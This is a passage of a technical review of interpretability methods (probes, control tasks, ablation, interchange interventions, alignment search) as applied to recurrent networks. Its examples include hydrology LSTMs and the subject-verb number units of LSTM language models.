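A trained network can rely on regional weather instead of local conditions. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) describes a GRU that hardly responded when researchers added a burst of rain to one square of the map. When they added the same burst to every square, it responded about as strongly as ground sensors do in natural storms. Real storms cover tens to hundreds of kilometers, so regional rain was a good enough proxy for local rain in training.

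A network's cell states can track a variable over time more closely than they match its spatial pattern, even when the cells must conserve water. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), the cell states of such a network correlated strongly with a satellite-based soil moisture product over time, but the two differed substantially in where the wettest areas were. Errors in the product's map may partly explain the difference.

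The 180-day shift can't detect a purely seasonal match. Shifting an annual wave by half a year reverses its sign, and a refitted linear probe can undo that by reversing the sign of its weights. A memory that held only the time of year would therefore keep almost its full score. In the second layer the score falls to 0.26, which shows that the memory there holds much more than a smooth annual wave. In the third layer it is 0.63, so such a wave could account for more of the match. As with single cells, pairing one year's memory with another year's soil would be a better control.

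*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind on language models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance using position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it. In rivers, season raises the same problem as position. A similar control is most important for snow, because snow is the most seasonal target and the appendix gives control scores only for soil.

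The probe's score also depends on the target. Lees and colleagues fitted the probe to a satellite soil moisture product as well, smoothed over seven days, and the median correlation was 0.64. The satellite product and the top layer of ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50, so the probe's lower score may be due as much to noise in the satellite data as to information missing from the memory. Although 0.64 is higher than 0.50, this doesn't show that the memory is closer to the truth than ERA5-Land is, because the probe's weights were fitted to the satellite series.

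### What a probe should beat

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this risk with a meaningless control task. In the paper's main example, the real task is to predict a word's part of speech from the activations. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

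They tested probes on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs that run over the text in both directions. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the control task, so it could memorize nearly all of the control labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6 percent and barely lowered the part-of-speech score.

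The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the two tasks differ in kind. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looks unselective by this measure but highly selective by other evidence, and questions whether random labels guarantee that the representation doesn't help the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations, which reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as how well the probe predicts them. Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy.

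In the river network, catchments would take the place of words. Researchers could assign each of the 669 catchments a random average wetness and fit the non-linear probe to those numbers. If the probe learned them nearly as well as the real averages, its small offsets would be weak evidence of what the memory holds.

Control tasks test the probe, but measuring the effect of the network's training requires a separate baseline. For this, Hewitt and Liang also probed a recurrent network with random weights, which received the same trained word vectors as ELMo. The second task in the table is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically.

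| Network | Part of speech, linear probe | Selectivity | Grammatical dependence, bilinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

Training the recurrent layers improved accuracy by less than one point for parts of speech, from 96.3 percent with random weights to 96.6 percent, and by five to ten points for grammatical dependence. A probe's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with its accuracy on an untrained network. The small gain for parts of speech is harder to interpret because the selectivity scores suggest that the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognizing words.

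Lees and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network. With small random weights, the forget gates sit near 0.5, so a cell loses 99.9 percent of its content within ten days and could not follow a slow store, however much random mixing helped. A fair baseline would have random weights but forget gates that cover the same range as the trained network's.

They also don't report a probe on the raw inputs, which is the most important missing comparison. Everything in the memory is a function of the past year's weather and the fixed attributes, so soil moisture can be decoded from the memory only to the extent that it can be computed from those inputs. The baseline probe must have the same history, because a probe on today's weather alone would do worse than a probe on any memory, trained or not. The full history has 1,095 daily values, but a few running averages of each series, over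 periods from a week to several months, would be a compact substitute.

The LSTM's memory would probably have a larger advantage over the raw weather history for snow than for soil moisture. Soil moisture is close to a running sum of rain minus evaporation in which older days count less. A linear probe on the weather history can approximate that sum, so the memory's advantage might be small. Snow depends on whether precipitation fell in freezing weather and how much has melted since, which no weighted sum of precipitation and temperature captures well. A clear advantage on snow would therefore be good evidence that the network had computed something like the amount of snow, rather than only carrying forward the weather inputs.

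### Decodable but perhaps unused

Even a probe that passes all these tests can't distinguish a snow cell that the network uses from a copy that it doesn't use. Lees and colleagues reply that training shaped the memory only to reduce the error in discharge, and they infer that the states it learned were useful for doing so.

The inference is hasty, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the output error and doesn't act separately on each decodable variable. The final day's discharge is one weighted sum of 64 hidden values, so 63 independent combinations of those values could change without affecting it. On earlier days, some of these combinations do affect the final discharge, through the gates. But training doesn't push the network to remove information that doesn't increase the output error.

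In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can decode a variable that the network's task does not require. They trained networks, some of them bidirectional LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that telling tenses apart could not help, and another on an equally large sample of mixed sentences. They then probed both sets for tense. For the version that uses the last hidden state, the probe scored 78.4 percent on networks trained only on the past tense and 80.4 percent on those trained on mixed sentences, where chance is 50 percent.

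Most of that came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the scores fell to 62.9 and 63.9, still above chance and still nearly equal.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of letters instead of language. The network received two strings and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. They also varied the network's size from 10 to 600 hidden units. The smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the c.

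So the reply fails as a general rule, but it may still hold for a particular variable. Soil moisture is a good candidate because the same rain produces more runoff from wet ground than from dry, so a network that predicts discharge well almost certainly needs to distinguish the two conditions. It could do this with a single running balance of rain and evaporation. All four soil layers would then be decodable from that balance to some degree, since they tend to rise and fall together, and good scores for all four would not show that the network tracks each layer separately.

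The river network may also have spare memory to store information that its predictions don't require. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) fitted a separate LSTM with a single memory cell to each of 513 catchments in the United States and reached a median score of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect prediction. One network for 669 catchments needs more than one cell, but it probably doesn't need all 64.

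Training a network to predict discharge also doesn't guarantee that its memory fully represents snowpack and soil water. In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) used 200 years of data from a simulated river, where both stores are known exactly and affect the flow. They trained an ordinary LSTM with 28 hidden values to predict the flow from the weather. The values that best matched snowpack and soil water agreed with them only partly, and the snow value declined much more gradually than the snow did. When they trained separate LSTMs to estimate the two stores and added those estimates as inputs, the test score rose from 0.62 to 0.73. The estimates should have added little if the ordinary network had already held both stores accurately and used them well. However, the larger system also learned from snow and soil data that the ordinary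 network never had, so the gain may not come only from gaps in the ordinary network's memory. The study also examined only single values, and a probe on all 28 might have found a closer match.

Researchers could also use a simulated river to test the reply for snow directly. They could switch off the simulator's snow routine, so that all precipitation counts as rain, and train an LSTM on the resulting discharge. Snow would then be useless for predicting discharge. They could still calculate how much snow the same weather would have produced and fit a probe for it. If this probe did nearly as well as one fitted to a network trained with the routine on, the usual snow score would be no evidence that encoding snow had helped reduce the training loss.

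## Removing units and measuring the damage

Ablation means removing a unit, usually by setting it to zero, and comparing the network's accuracy before and after, without retraining. A probe gives a memory cell and an unused copy of it the same score, but ablation can distinguish them because removing the copy changes nothing. If removing a unit causes errors, the rest of the network can't do that part of the task without it. Ablation tests only whether a unit is needed, and a unit can contribute to the output without being needed if other units do the same work.

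### Two units out of 1,300

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb is plural because "boys" is plural, although the noun just before the verb is singular. A network that reads one word at a time has to retain the subject's number past "car". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) looked for the units that do this in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

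They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns and gave the network each sentence up to the verb. An answer counted as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 had an exceptional effect on accuracy. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

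| Between subject and verb | Subject | Second noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | singular | none | 100 | – | – |
| Nothing | plural | none | 100 | – | – |
| "near the car" | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "near the car" | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| "near the car" | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "near the car" | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
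| "near the car kindly" | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| "near the car kindly" | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Without unit 776, the network does no better than chance when a singular noun follows a plural subject. Unit 988 matters when a plural noun follows a singular subject. Neither unit is needed when the verb comes straight after the subject. The distance between subject and verb has some effect even without a second noun. When "openly and deliberately" precedes the verb, removing 776 lowers accuracy by 20 points for plural subjects, and removing 988 lowers it by 17 for singular ones.

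The largest of 1,300 effects may be large by chance, but chance can't explain drops of 44 and 33 points, because the sampling error with 600 sentences is only about two points. The choice of test sentences matters more. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, while removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. A researcher who tested only natural text could have missed unit 988.

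### How the units hold a number

Lakretz and colleagues also plotted the gates of both units, averaged over many sentences. When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and a negative value enters the cell. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays high until the verb, so a noun in between doesn't overwrite the stored value. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Ideally the input gate would close fully right after the subject, but it is still partly open at the next word. That might help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

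The output weights fit the same account. Each unit's weights to singular verb forms are clearly separate from its weights to plural forms, and their signs make the stored value favor the correct forms. Two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300, don't show this separation. The ablation damage, the gates and the output weights are fairly independent kinds of evidence, and together they are much stronger than the ablation alone.

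The evidence about what controls the gates is weaker. Lakretz and colleagues used a linear probe to find units that encode syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, and its activity drops right after. Its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which would preserve the stored number. But removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing unit 776 or 988. Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on sentences with a second noun, but the evidence for unit 1150's own role is mostly its activity and connections.

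### A second code for short distances

Removing either number unit does little harm in short sentences because the network also stores number elsewhere. To show this, Lakretz and colleagues left out the two units and trained a linear probe on the rest of the network's activity at the subject. They then tested the probe on later words in sentences whose two nouns differ in number. They scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means it separated singular from plural perfectly, 0.5 is chance and 0 means its answers were perfectly reversed. The score stayed fairly high for several words and then fell to 0 around the second noun. The other units therefore encode the number of the latest noun, which reliably matches the subject's number only when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb.

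Ten of the short-range units had output weights like those of the long-range pair. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten, of which 1,000 were tested.

Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They didn't quantify this, but they suggest that the short-range units interfere. If so, the network can give the wrong answer even when a unit with a causal role tracks the subject correctly, because other units outweigh it.

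### Twenty Italian networks

A pair of specialized units could be an accident of one training run. To test this, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) took an existing Italian LSTM and trained 19 more on the same text with different random starting weights (*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*). For each network, they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten.

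On sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun, accuracy fell to chance in all 20 networks after each lost fewer than four units. In 19 of them, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as in English. For grammatical gender, removing three units similarly reduced average accuracy to 56 percent for masculine subjects followed by feminine nouns and 52 percent for the reverse. The mechanism therefore isn't specific to one training run, although all 20 networks shared an architecture and a training text.

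Removing still more units lowered accuracy on plural subjects to about 10 percent. The damaged networks nearly always chose the singular rather than guessing, which Lakretz and colleagues call a default bias. This bias makes behavior that survives ablation harder to interpret, because a network that always chose the singular would score 100 percent on singular subjects without storing any information about them.

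### Zero is also a value

When a unit is set to zero, the rest of the network still receives a value and responds to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. It can be far from neutral in an LSTM, where a forget gate at 0 erases its cell and an output gate at 0 blocks the cell's output. An ordinary unit may also never output zero in normal operation, in which case the damage may come from the unusual value rather than from missing information.

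Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how much of a signal an ablation removes. It compares a unit's value in a sentence with its value in a matched sentence of the opposite class, such as one with a plural subject in place of a singular one. With m for the midpoint of the two values, Δ for the value in the matched sentence minus the value in the original, and v for the value that the researcher writes in, the dose is:

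```
λ = 2(m − v) / Δ
```

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the unit the value it would have in the opposite class. Ahmad and colleagues developed the formula for another type of language model, but it also helps explain the number units. The English units are one-sided, each specialized for one number, but in seven of the Italian networks the top unit is two-sided and stores singular and plural with opposite signs. The table gives the doses for idealized units of each kind, assuming as many singular as plural sentences.

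| Unit | Value for singular | Value for plural | Dose of zero, singular subject | Dose of zero, plural subject | Dose of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-sided | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the one-sided unit to zero fully reverses its number signal in singular sentences and changes nothing in plural ones. Removing unit 988 likewise caused damage only in singular sentences. The unit may still matter for plural subjects. If its value is normally near zero after a plural subject, the ablation hardly changed it, and that near-zero value may itself help the network choose a plural verb.

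Mean ablation, which fixes the unit at its average over a set of inputs, would treat singular and plural subjects alike. Resample ablation uses the unit's value from another, randomly chosen input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers these two methods because they keep activations closer to their usual range and delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. The choice of inputs therefore determines what the test removes. For example, averaging over sentences that differ only in the subject's number deletes the number and keeps the rest of the unit's content.

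Replacing the two-sided unit's activation with its mean sets it to 0, a value it never takes. A random replacement is always a real value, but half the time it comes from a sentence with the same number and so changes nothing. Choosing a replacement from a sentence with the opposite number would avoid this and turn the ablation into an interchange intervention. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that does the least damage, which need not be the mean, so that any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with the mean.

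### Following influence along paths

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020), Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied the same English network and sentences, at first without removing units. They made a number-neutral version of each subject by averaging the word vectors of its singular and plural forms. They then used integrated gradients, as Kratzert and colleagues did for the snow cell, with the neutral vector as the baseline. They measured the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

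The sensitivity of this quantity to the subject's number is a sum over all the routes from the subject through the gates and cells to the verb. The share of one path is the average of a product of derivatives:

```
influence of path n_0 → n_1 → ... → n_k
    = average of (∂n_1/∂n_0 × ∂n_2/∂n_1 × ... × ∂n_k/∂n_{k−1})
```

One path had the largest positive influence in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's cell state through the candidate, passes to the second layer's cell state in the same way, and stays there until the verb. When Lu and colleagues divided the second-layer part of this path among that layer's 650 units, the two most influential were 776 and 988, the same two that a different method had identified.

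Ablation and influence give different results in two respects. Lu and colleagues found both units influential for both numbers, and they suggest that zero was a poor choice of neutral value in the ablation study, which the dose calculation supports. They also found both units influential when the verb directly follows the subject, although removing either unit does little harm there. These results are compatible because influence measures what a unit contributes while the rest of the network is intact, whereas ablation tests whether the network still works without that unit, and the short-range units are sufficient at that distance.

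When a second noun comes between the subject and the verb, the positive influence is spread over 6,946 paths, and the main path accounts for 10 percent of it for singular subjects and 5 percent for plural ones. Lu and colleagues then ran a removal test by fixing chosen parts of the network at their average values.

| What the network keeps | Nouns agree | Nouns differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
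| Everything | 96 | 77 | 87 |
| Only the subject's main path | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 72 | 30 | 51 |
| Everything except the second noun's main path | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The first two columns average over singular and plural subjects. Keeping only the subject's path leaves accuracy well above chance but far below the whole network's. Removing the subject's path lowers average accuracy to 51 percent. The network is then right 72 percent of the time when the nouns agree and only 30 percent when they differ, so it is largely following the wrong noun rather than guessing. Removing the second noun's path raises accuracy, because that path pulls the verb towards the wrong number.

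### Backups

When several units store the same information, removing any one of them may do no harm. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), a model that sorts sequences lost 3.1 percent accuracy when the researchers removed any one of a group of components, and 43.8 percent when they removed the whole group.

Removing units jointly would address this, but there are too many combinations to test them all, since 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and far more larger sets. The Italian study avoided this by removing units in order of the damage each caused on its own. This can miss backups, because a backup does little until the main unit is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how large the problem can be in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Eight heads are known backups for three others. Ranking heads by individual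 damage separated the backups from the other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the main three were removed scored 0.94. Researchers could similarly rank all the units in a recurrent network again after each removal.

Another remedy is to remove a direction (a weighted combination of units) instead of a single unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size.

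A network may also seem to repair itself after an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later components partly compensated for removed attention heads in several models, although the effect was imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than backup components that switch on when needed. They gradually weakened the main signal in models that judge statements true or false and measured how 81 later directions responded. For 52 of them, the contribution to the verdict increased steadily as the signal weakened. The main signal causes these directions to work against it even in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. An increase after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is a backup.

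Retraining a model after removing a unit tests whether the task requires that unit, not just whether the original model relied on it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found that one dimension in a set of word vectors dominated almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained the models, a second dimension became dominant, and deleting both did not lower the performance of the retrained models. The original models therefore relied on a dimension that the tasks didn't require.

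### Broad damage and narrow damage

A unit can be essential to a task without storing the variable a researcher has in mind. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained recurrent networks to repeat words sound by sound, then removed units to imitate brain damage and retested the networks. The tests include real and invented words, which helps to reveal general damage. If removing a unit made the output stop too early, errors would rise for both kinds of word, but someone who tested only real words might conclude that the unit stored vocabulary.

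Control tasks and control units guard against this mistake. The English number units pass the control-task check, since removing either one barely affects performance on short sentences. For control units, researchers remove random sets of the same size to see whether losing that many units would hurt performance anyway. A double dissociation, in which removing one part harms task A but spares task B and removing another part does the reverse, is even better evidence because general damage can't easily produce both results.

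Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations in recurrent networks with 256 units. In one task, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and color at the same time. A third input, the context, is +1 or −1 and sets which of the two the network must report. The researchers trained ten networks on this task, and the networks were right about 87 percent of the time.

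They first fitted a linear probe for each variable at the end of the trial. Scaling the probe's weights to length 1 gives a direction v, which they removed from the hidden state at every step:

```
h ← h − (h · v) v
```

The context probe accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the variance in context, but removing its direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent. Removing the directions for motion and color, whose probes accounted for about 77 and 76 percent of the variance, also had negligible effects. Even a nearly perfect probe can thus find a direction that isn't necessary for the network's accuracy.

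The network still needs the context to determine which evidence to report. But the context is an input at every step, so the network can use it without keeping it in memory. Other directions in the memory may also carry the same information. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the context only at the start of a trial, which would force the network to keep it in memory. They could also fit a new probe after the removal to check whether the context is still decodable.

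Saha and colleagues found a double dissociation when they removed larger parts of the memory, but not when they removed any selection of single units. They learned a linear map that rewrites the 256 hidden values as new coordinates, with one block sufficient for motion decisions and another for color decisions. Setting a 15-coordinate motion block to zero reduced motion accuracy by about 39 percent and left color accuracy nearly intact. Removing the color block had the opposite effect.

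A flexible enough map might create a separation that isn't in the network, so they compared the learned maps with two controls. Each map's score was the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. The learned maps averaged 0.26, random maps that stretched the hidden state by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The separation therefore depends on structure in the trained network.

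In other networks, trained on 11 tasks at once, the activation function made a large difference. For two unrelated tasks, removing single units gave a clear double dissociation in networks with softplus, which is never negative. In networks with tanh, the score was 0 for single units and 0.47 for learned subspaces. LSTMs also use tanh, yet Lakretz and colleagues found single number units in them. One reason may be that an LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, so one cell can easily preserve a value on its own.

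### Which variable the damage points to

Even when removing a unit causes only narrow damage, this does not establish which variable the unit stores. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the subject is also the first noun, so the English results are equally consistent with a unit that stores the subject's number and one that stores the first noun's number.

The Italian study included sentences that distinguish these readings. In "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the main number unit returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend", which a unit that stored only the first noun's number wouldn't do. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the unit held the number of "son" until "avoids".

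This behavior led to the prediction that the network would often get "loves" wrong when the two subjects differ in number, because it has no reliable way to carry the number of "girl" past "fathers" while the unit is occupied with "son". Its accuracy on such sentences was indeed below chance, although it made almost no errors when the second subject came after the first verb. Italian speakers also found the nested sentences harder but stayed above chance.

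These results come from intact networks, and an ablation could test this interpretation more directly. When the main subject is plural and the nested one is singular, the top units may carry the main subject's number and cause the error at the nested verb by interfering there. If so, removing them should make the main verb wrong and the nested verb right. General damage to the network would be unlikely to correct the nested verb. The default towards the singular could also correct it, however, so the test should also use gender, for which the Italian networks showed no such default.

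## Writing a different value into the memory

Replacing a unit's value with one from another run is a stricter test of what the unit stores than removing the unit, because researchers must predict a particular new output rather than just worse behavior, which could have many causes. If a unit stores the subject's number, a value from a plural sentence should make the verb plural, and a value from a singular sentence should make it singular. General damage could produce one of these changes, as the Italian networks' default to the singular shows, but it is very unlikely to produce both.

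### Swapping a count

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of the network's memory in one run (the base) with the same part from another run (the source), then lets the base run continue with its own remaining inputs. The researcher makes the same swap in the proposed explanation to predict the network's output. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches this prediction.

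Suppose a network receives some items and then a signal, after which it must produce one response per item and an end mark. The base run has three items and the source run has five. Just after the signal, we copy the part of the memory that supposedly holds the count from the source run into the base run. The base run should now produce five responses and the end mark. Four responses, or five without the end mark, would count as a failure.

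The test is informative only because it changes part of the memory and leaves the rest as it was. The memory holds everything a recurrent network retains from its past inputs, so copying all of it would make the base run continue as the source run would have, however the network represented the count.

A swap can also distinguish two ways of counting. A network could keep one number, the count of responses still to come, which rises with every item and falls with every response. Or it could keep two numbers, the count of items seen and the count of responses made, and stop when they match. Suppose we make the swap when the base run has produced one of its three responses and the source run has just reached the signal.

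| Explanation | Value before the swap | Value after the swap | Further responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 2 still to come | 5 still to come | 5 | 6 |
| Two numbers, swap of "items seen" | 3 seen, 1 made | 5 seen, 1 made | 4 | 5 |
| The swap has no effect | – | – | 2 | 3 |

For a variable such as snow, researchers can predict how much the output should change. They could take the value of the Clearwater network's snow cell on 1 April of a snowy year, copy it into the run for a year with little snow on the same date, and continue with the second year's weather. If the cell stores snow, the total predicted discharge during the melt should rise by roughly the difference in snow between the two years, less some evaporation. The season can't explain the change, because the date is the same in both runs.

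### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

In an early experiment of this kind, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) wrote computed values into the memory instead of copied ones. *Under the Hood* studied an English LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They trained probes to predict from its activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the second layer's cell state was 91 percent accurate on average when the network went on to choose the right verb, but only 65 percent accurate when it chose the wrong one. This gap already existed at the subject, before any other noun could interfere, so the researchers decided to correct the memory there.

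They paused the network just after the subject and asked the probes for the verb's number. They then moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error E. For the cell state, the edit is:

```
c ← c − 0.5 × ∂E/∂c
```

The researchers edited the hidden and cell states of both layers in this way and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words. The effect also lasted, as probes at later words were more accurate than without the edit, including probes on the gates, which the researchers hadn't edited.

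The result is less firm than the percentages suggest, because the test set contains only 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The gains are three more correct sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. The test also pushed the memory only toward the correct number. If the probe's direction carries grammatical number, pushing the opposite way should make the network choose wrong verbs in easy sentences, which would be a more demanding test. An equally large push in a random direction would have been a useful control. Still, an edit to something like the idle bracket cell could never have had this effect, so at least some of what these probes found affects the choice of verb.

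### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping single cells fails when a variable is spread over several of them. Suppose a network has two memory cells and needs to store a count and a phase, which is −1 while it sees items and +1 while it responds. The first cell holds count plus phase, and the second holds count minus phase. A base run with count 3 in the item phase has the values (2, 4), and a source run with count 5 in the response phase has (6, 4). We want to change the base run's count to 5 and keep it in the item phase, which requires (4, 6). Copying the first cell from the source gives (6, 4), which changes the phase as well as the count. Copying the second changes nothing, because both runs have 4 there.

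Distributed alignment search solves this by learning new coordinates for the memory. It rotates both memories, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

```
h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (1 − D) Q h_base + D Q h_source ]
```

Q is the rotation, and D selects the coordinates to swap. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only Q, to bring the outputs after the swap closer to those the proposed explanation predicts. In the two-cell example, a 45-degree rotation puts the count on one axis and the phase on the other, and swapping the count axis gives (4, 6).

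Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to the counting task described above, with 1 to 20 items. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers until each was more than 99 percent accurate. No symbol in the training data stands for a number, so the networks had to develop some form of count themselves. For each network and each explanation, Grant et al. trained the rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on another 1,000. A swap counted as correct only if every response and the end mark matched the prediction.

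In one version of the task, the items come in three kinds and the response is a separate symbol. In this version, the one-number explanation fit the recurrent networks clearly better than the two-number one. The fit appeared early in training, with alignment and task accuracy rising and leveling off at about the same time. The fit was also better in networks with more hidden values.

In an LSTM with 20 units, two cells visibly rose and fell with the count, but copying both from the source run gave the predicted output in only 39.9 percent of cases. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. With counts sampled as in this study, even a swap that had no effect would score roughly 8 percent, because some pairs of runs have equal counts and swapping between them should change nothing.

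### Where the count stops behaving like a number

Even in the networks that fitted well, the count didn't behave quite like a variable in a computer program, which can be changed from 2 to 19 as reliably as from 2 to 3. In a GRU with 128 hidden values, the accuracy of swaps declined fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the difference between them grew. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable "graded", and point out that people make similar errors with numbers. One possible cause is that small counts are more common in training, because every sequence that reaches 15 has passed through 2. The data for fitting the rotation have the same imbalance, so some of the failures may come from the rotation rather than the network.

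The fit was much worse after a small change to the task, in which the same symbol served as both item and response. The GRUs still solved the task, but no rotation fitted either explanation well. A plot of one such memory suggests why. The memory moves along a line as the items arrive, jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the signal, and then moves forward again in the same direction. Its speed depends on how many items there were. Neither explanation matches this movement, because one involves a count that goes down and the other a pair of counts that rise at a fixed rate. Grant and colleagues wrote another program to match the pattern more closely, but it scored only 58.1 percent with a rotation.

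They then allowed linear maps that can stretch and skew the memory as well as rotate it. Accuracy for these GRUs rose above 95 percent for both the one-number and the two-number explanation. They suggest this is probably because the number still to come equals the items seen minus the responses made, so a linear map can build the variable of one explanation from those of the other. For the two-number swaps to work mid-response, though, the memory must contain more than this difference, since "two still to come" could mean three items and one response, or nine items and seven responses. High scores for both explanations therefore suggest that both totals are available in the memory, but don't show which explanation the network ordinarily uses.

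The transformers solved the same task without a running count. A transformer can read all earlier symbols at every step, so it doesn't need to carry a summary forward. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer state at the latest position with one from another sequence. In 96.4 percent of cases, the output still followed the original sequence. In a recurrent network, the same operation would have switched the output to the other sequence.

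They also prove that a shallow transformer cannot carry a running count through a long sequence, because the count can advance by only one step per layer. These models had two layers, and they appear instead to give each item the value 1 and each response −1 and to add everything up again at every step. Swaps based on this explanation succeeded in 80 percent of cases, and in 93.5 percent for models trained with meaningless filler symbols among the items, which prevented them from using position as a proxy for the count.

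### Items stored at different scales

All of these searches assume that each variable has its own directions in the memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes GRUs that violate this assumption. The networks read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and had to repeat them in order. The researchers tried three kinds of edit on the final memory. One swapped the learned directions assigned to a single position in the sequence, and another swapped the learned directions assigned to each pair of neighboring symbols. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network produced the intended sequence.

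| Hidden values | Unedited task | Swap by position | Swap by pair | Edit by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

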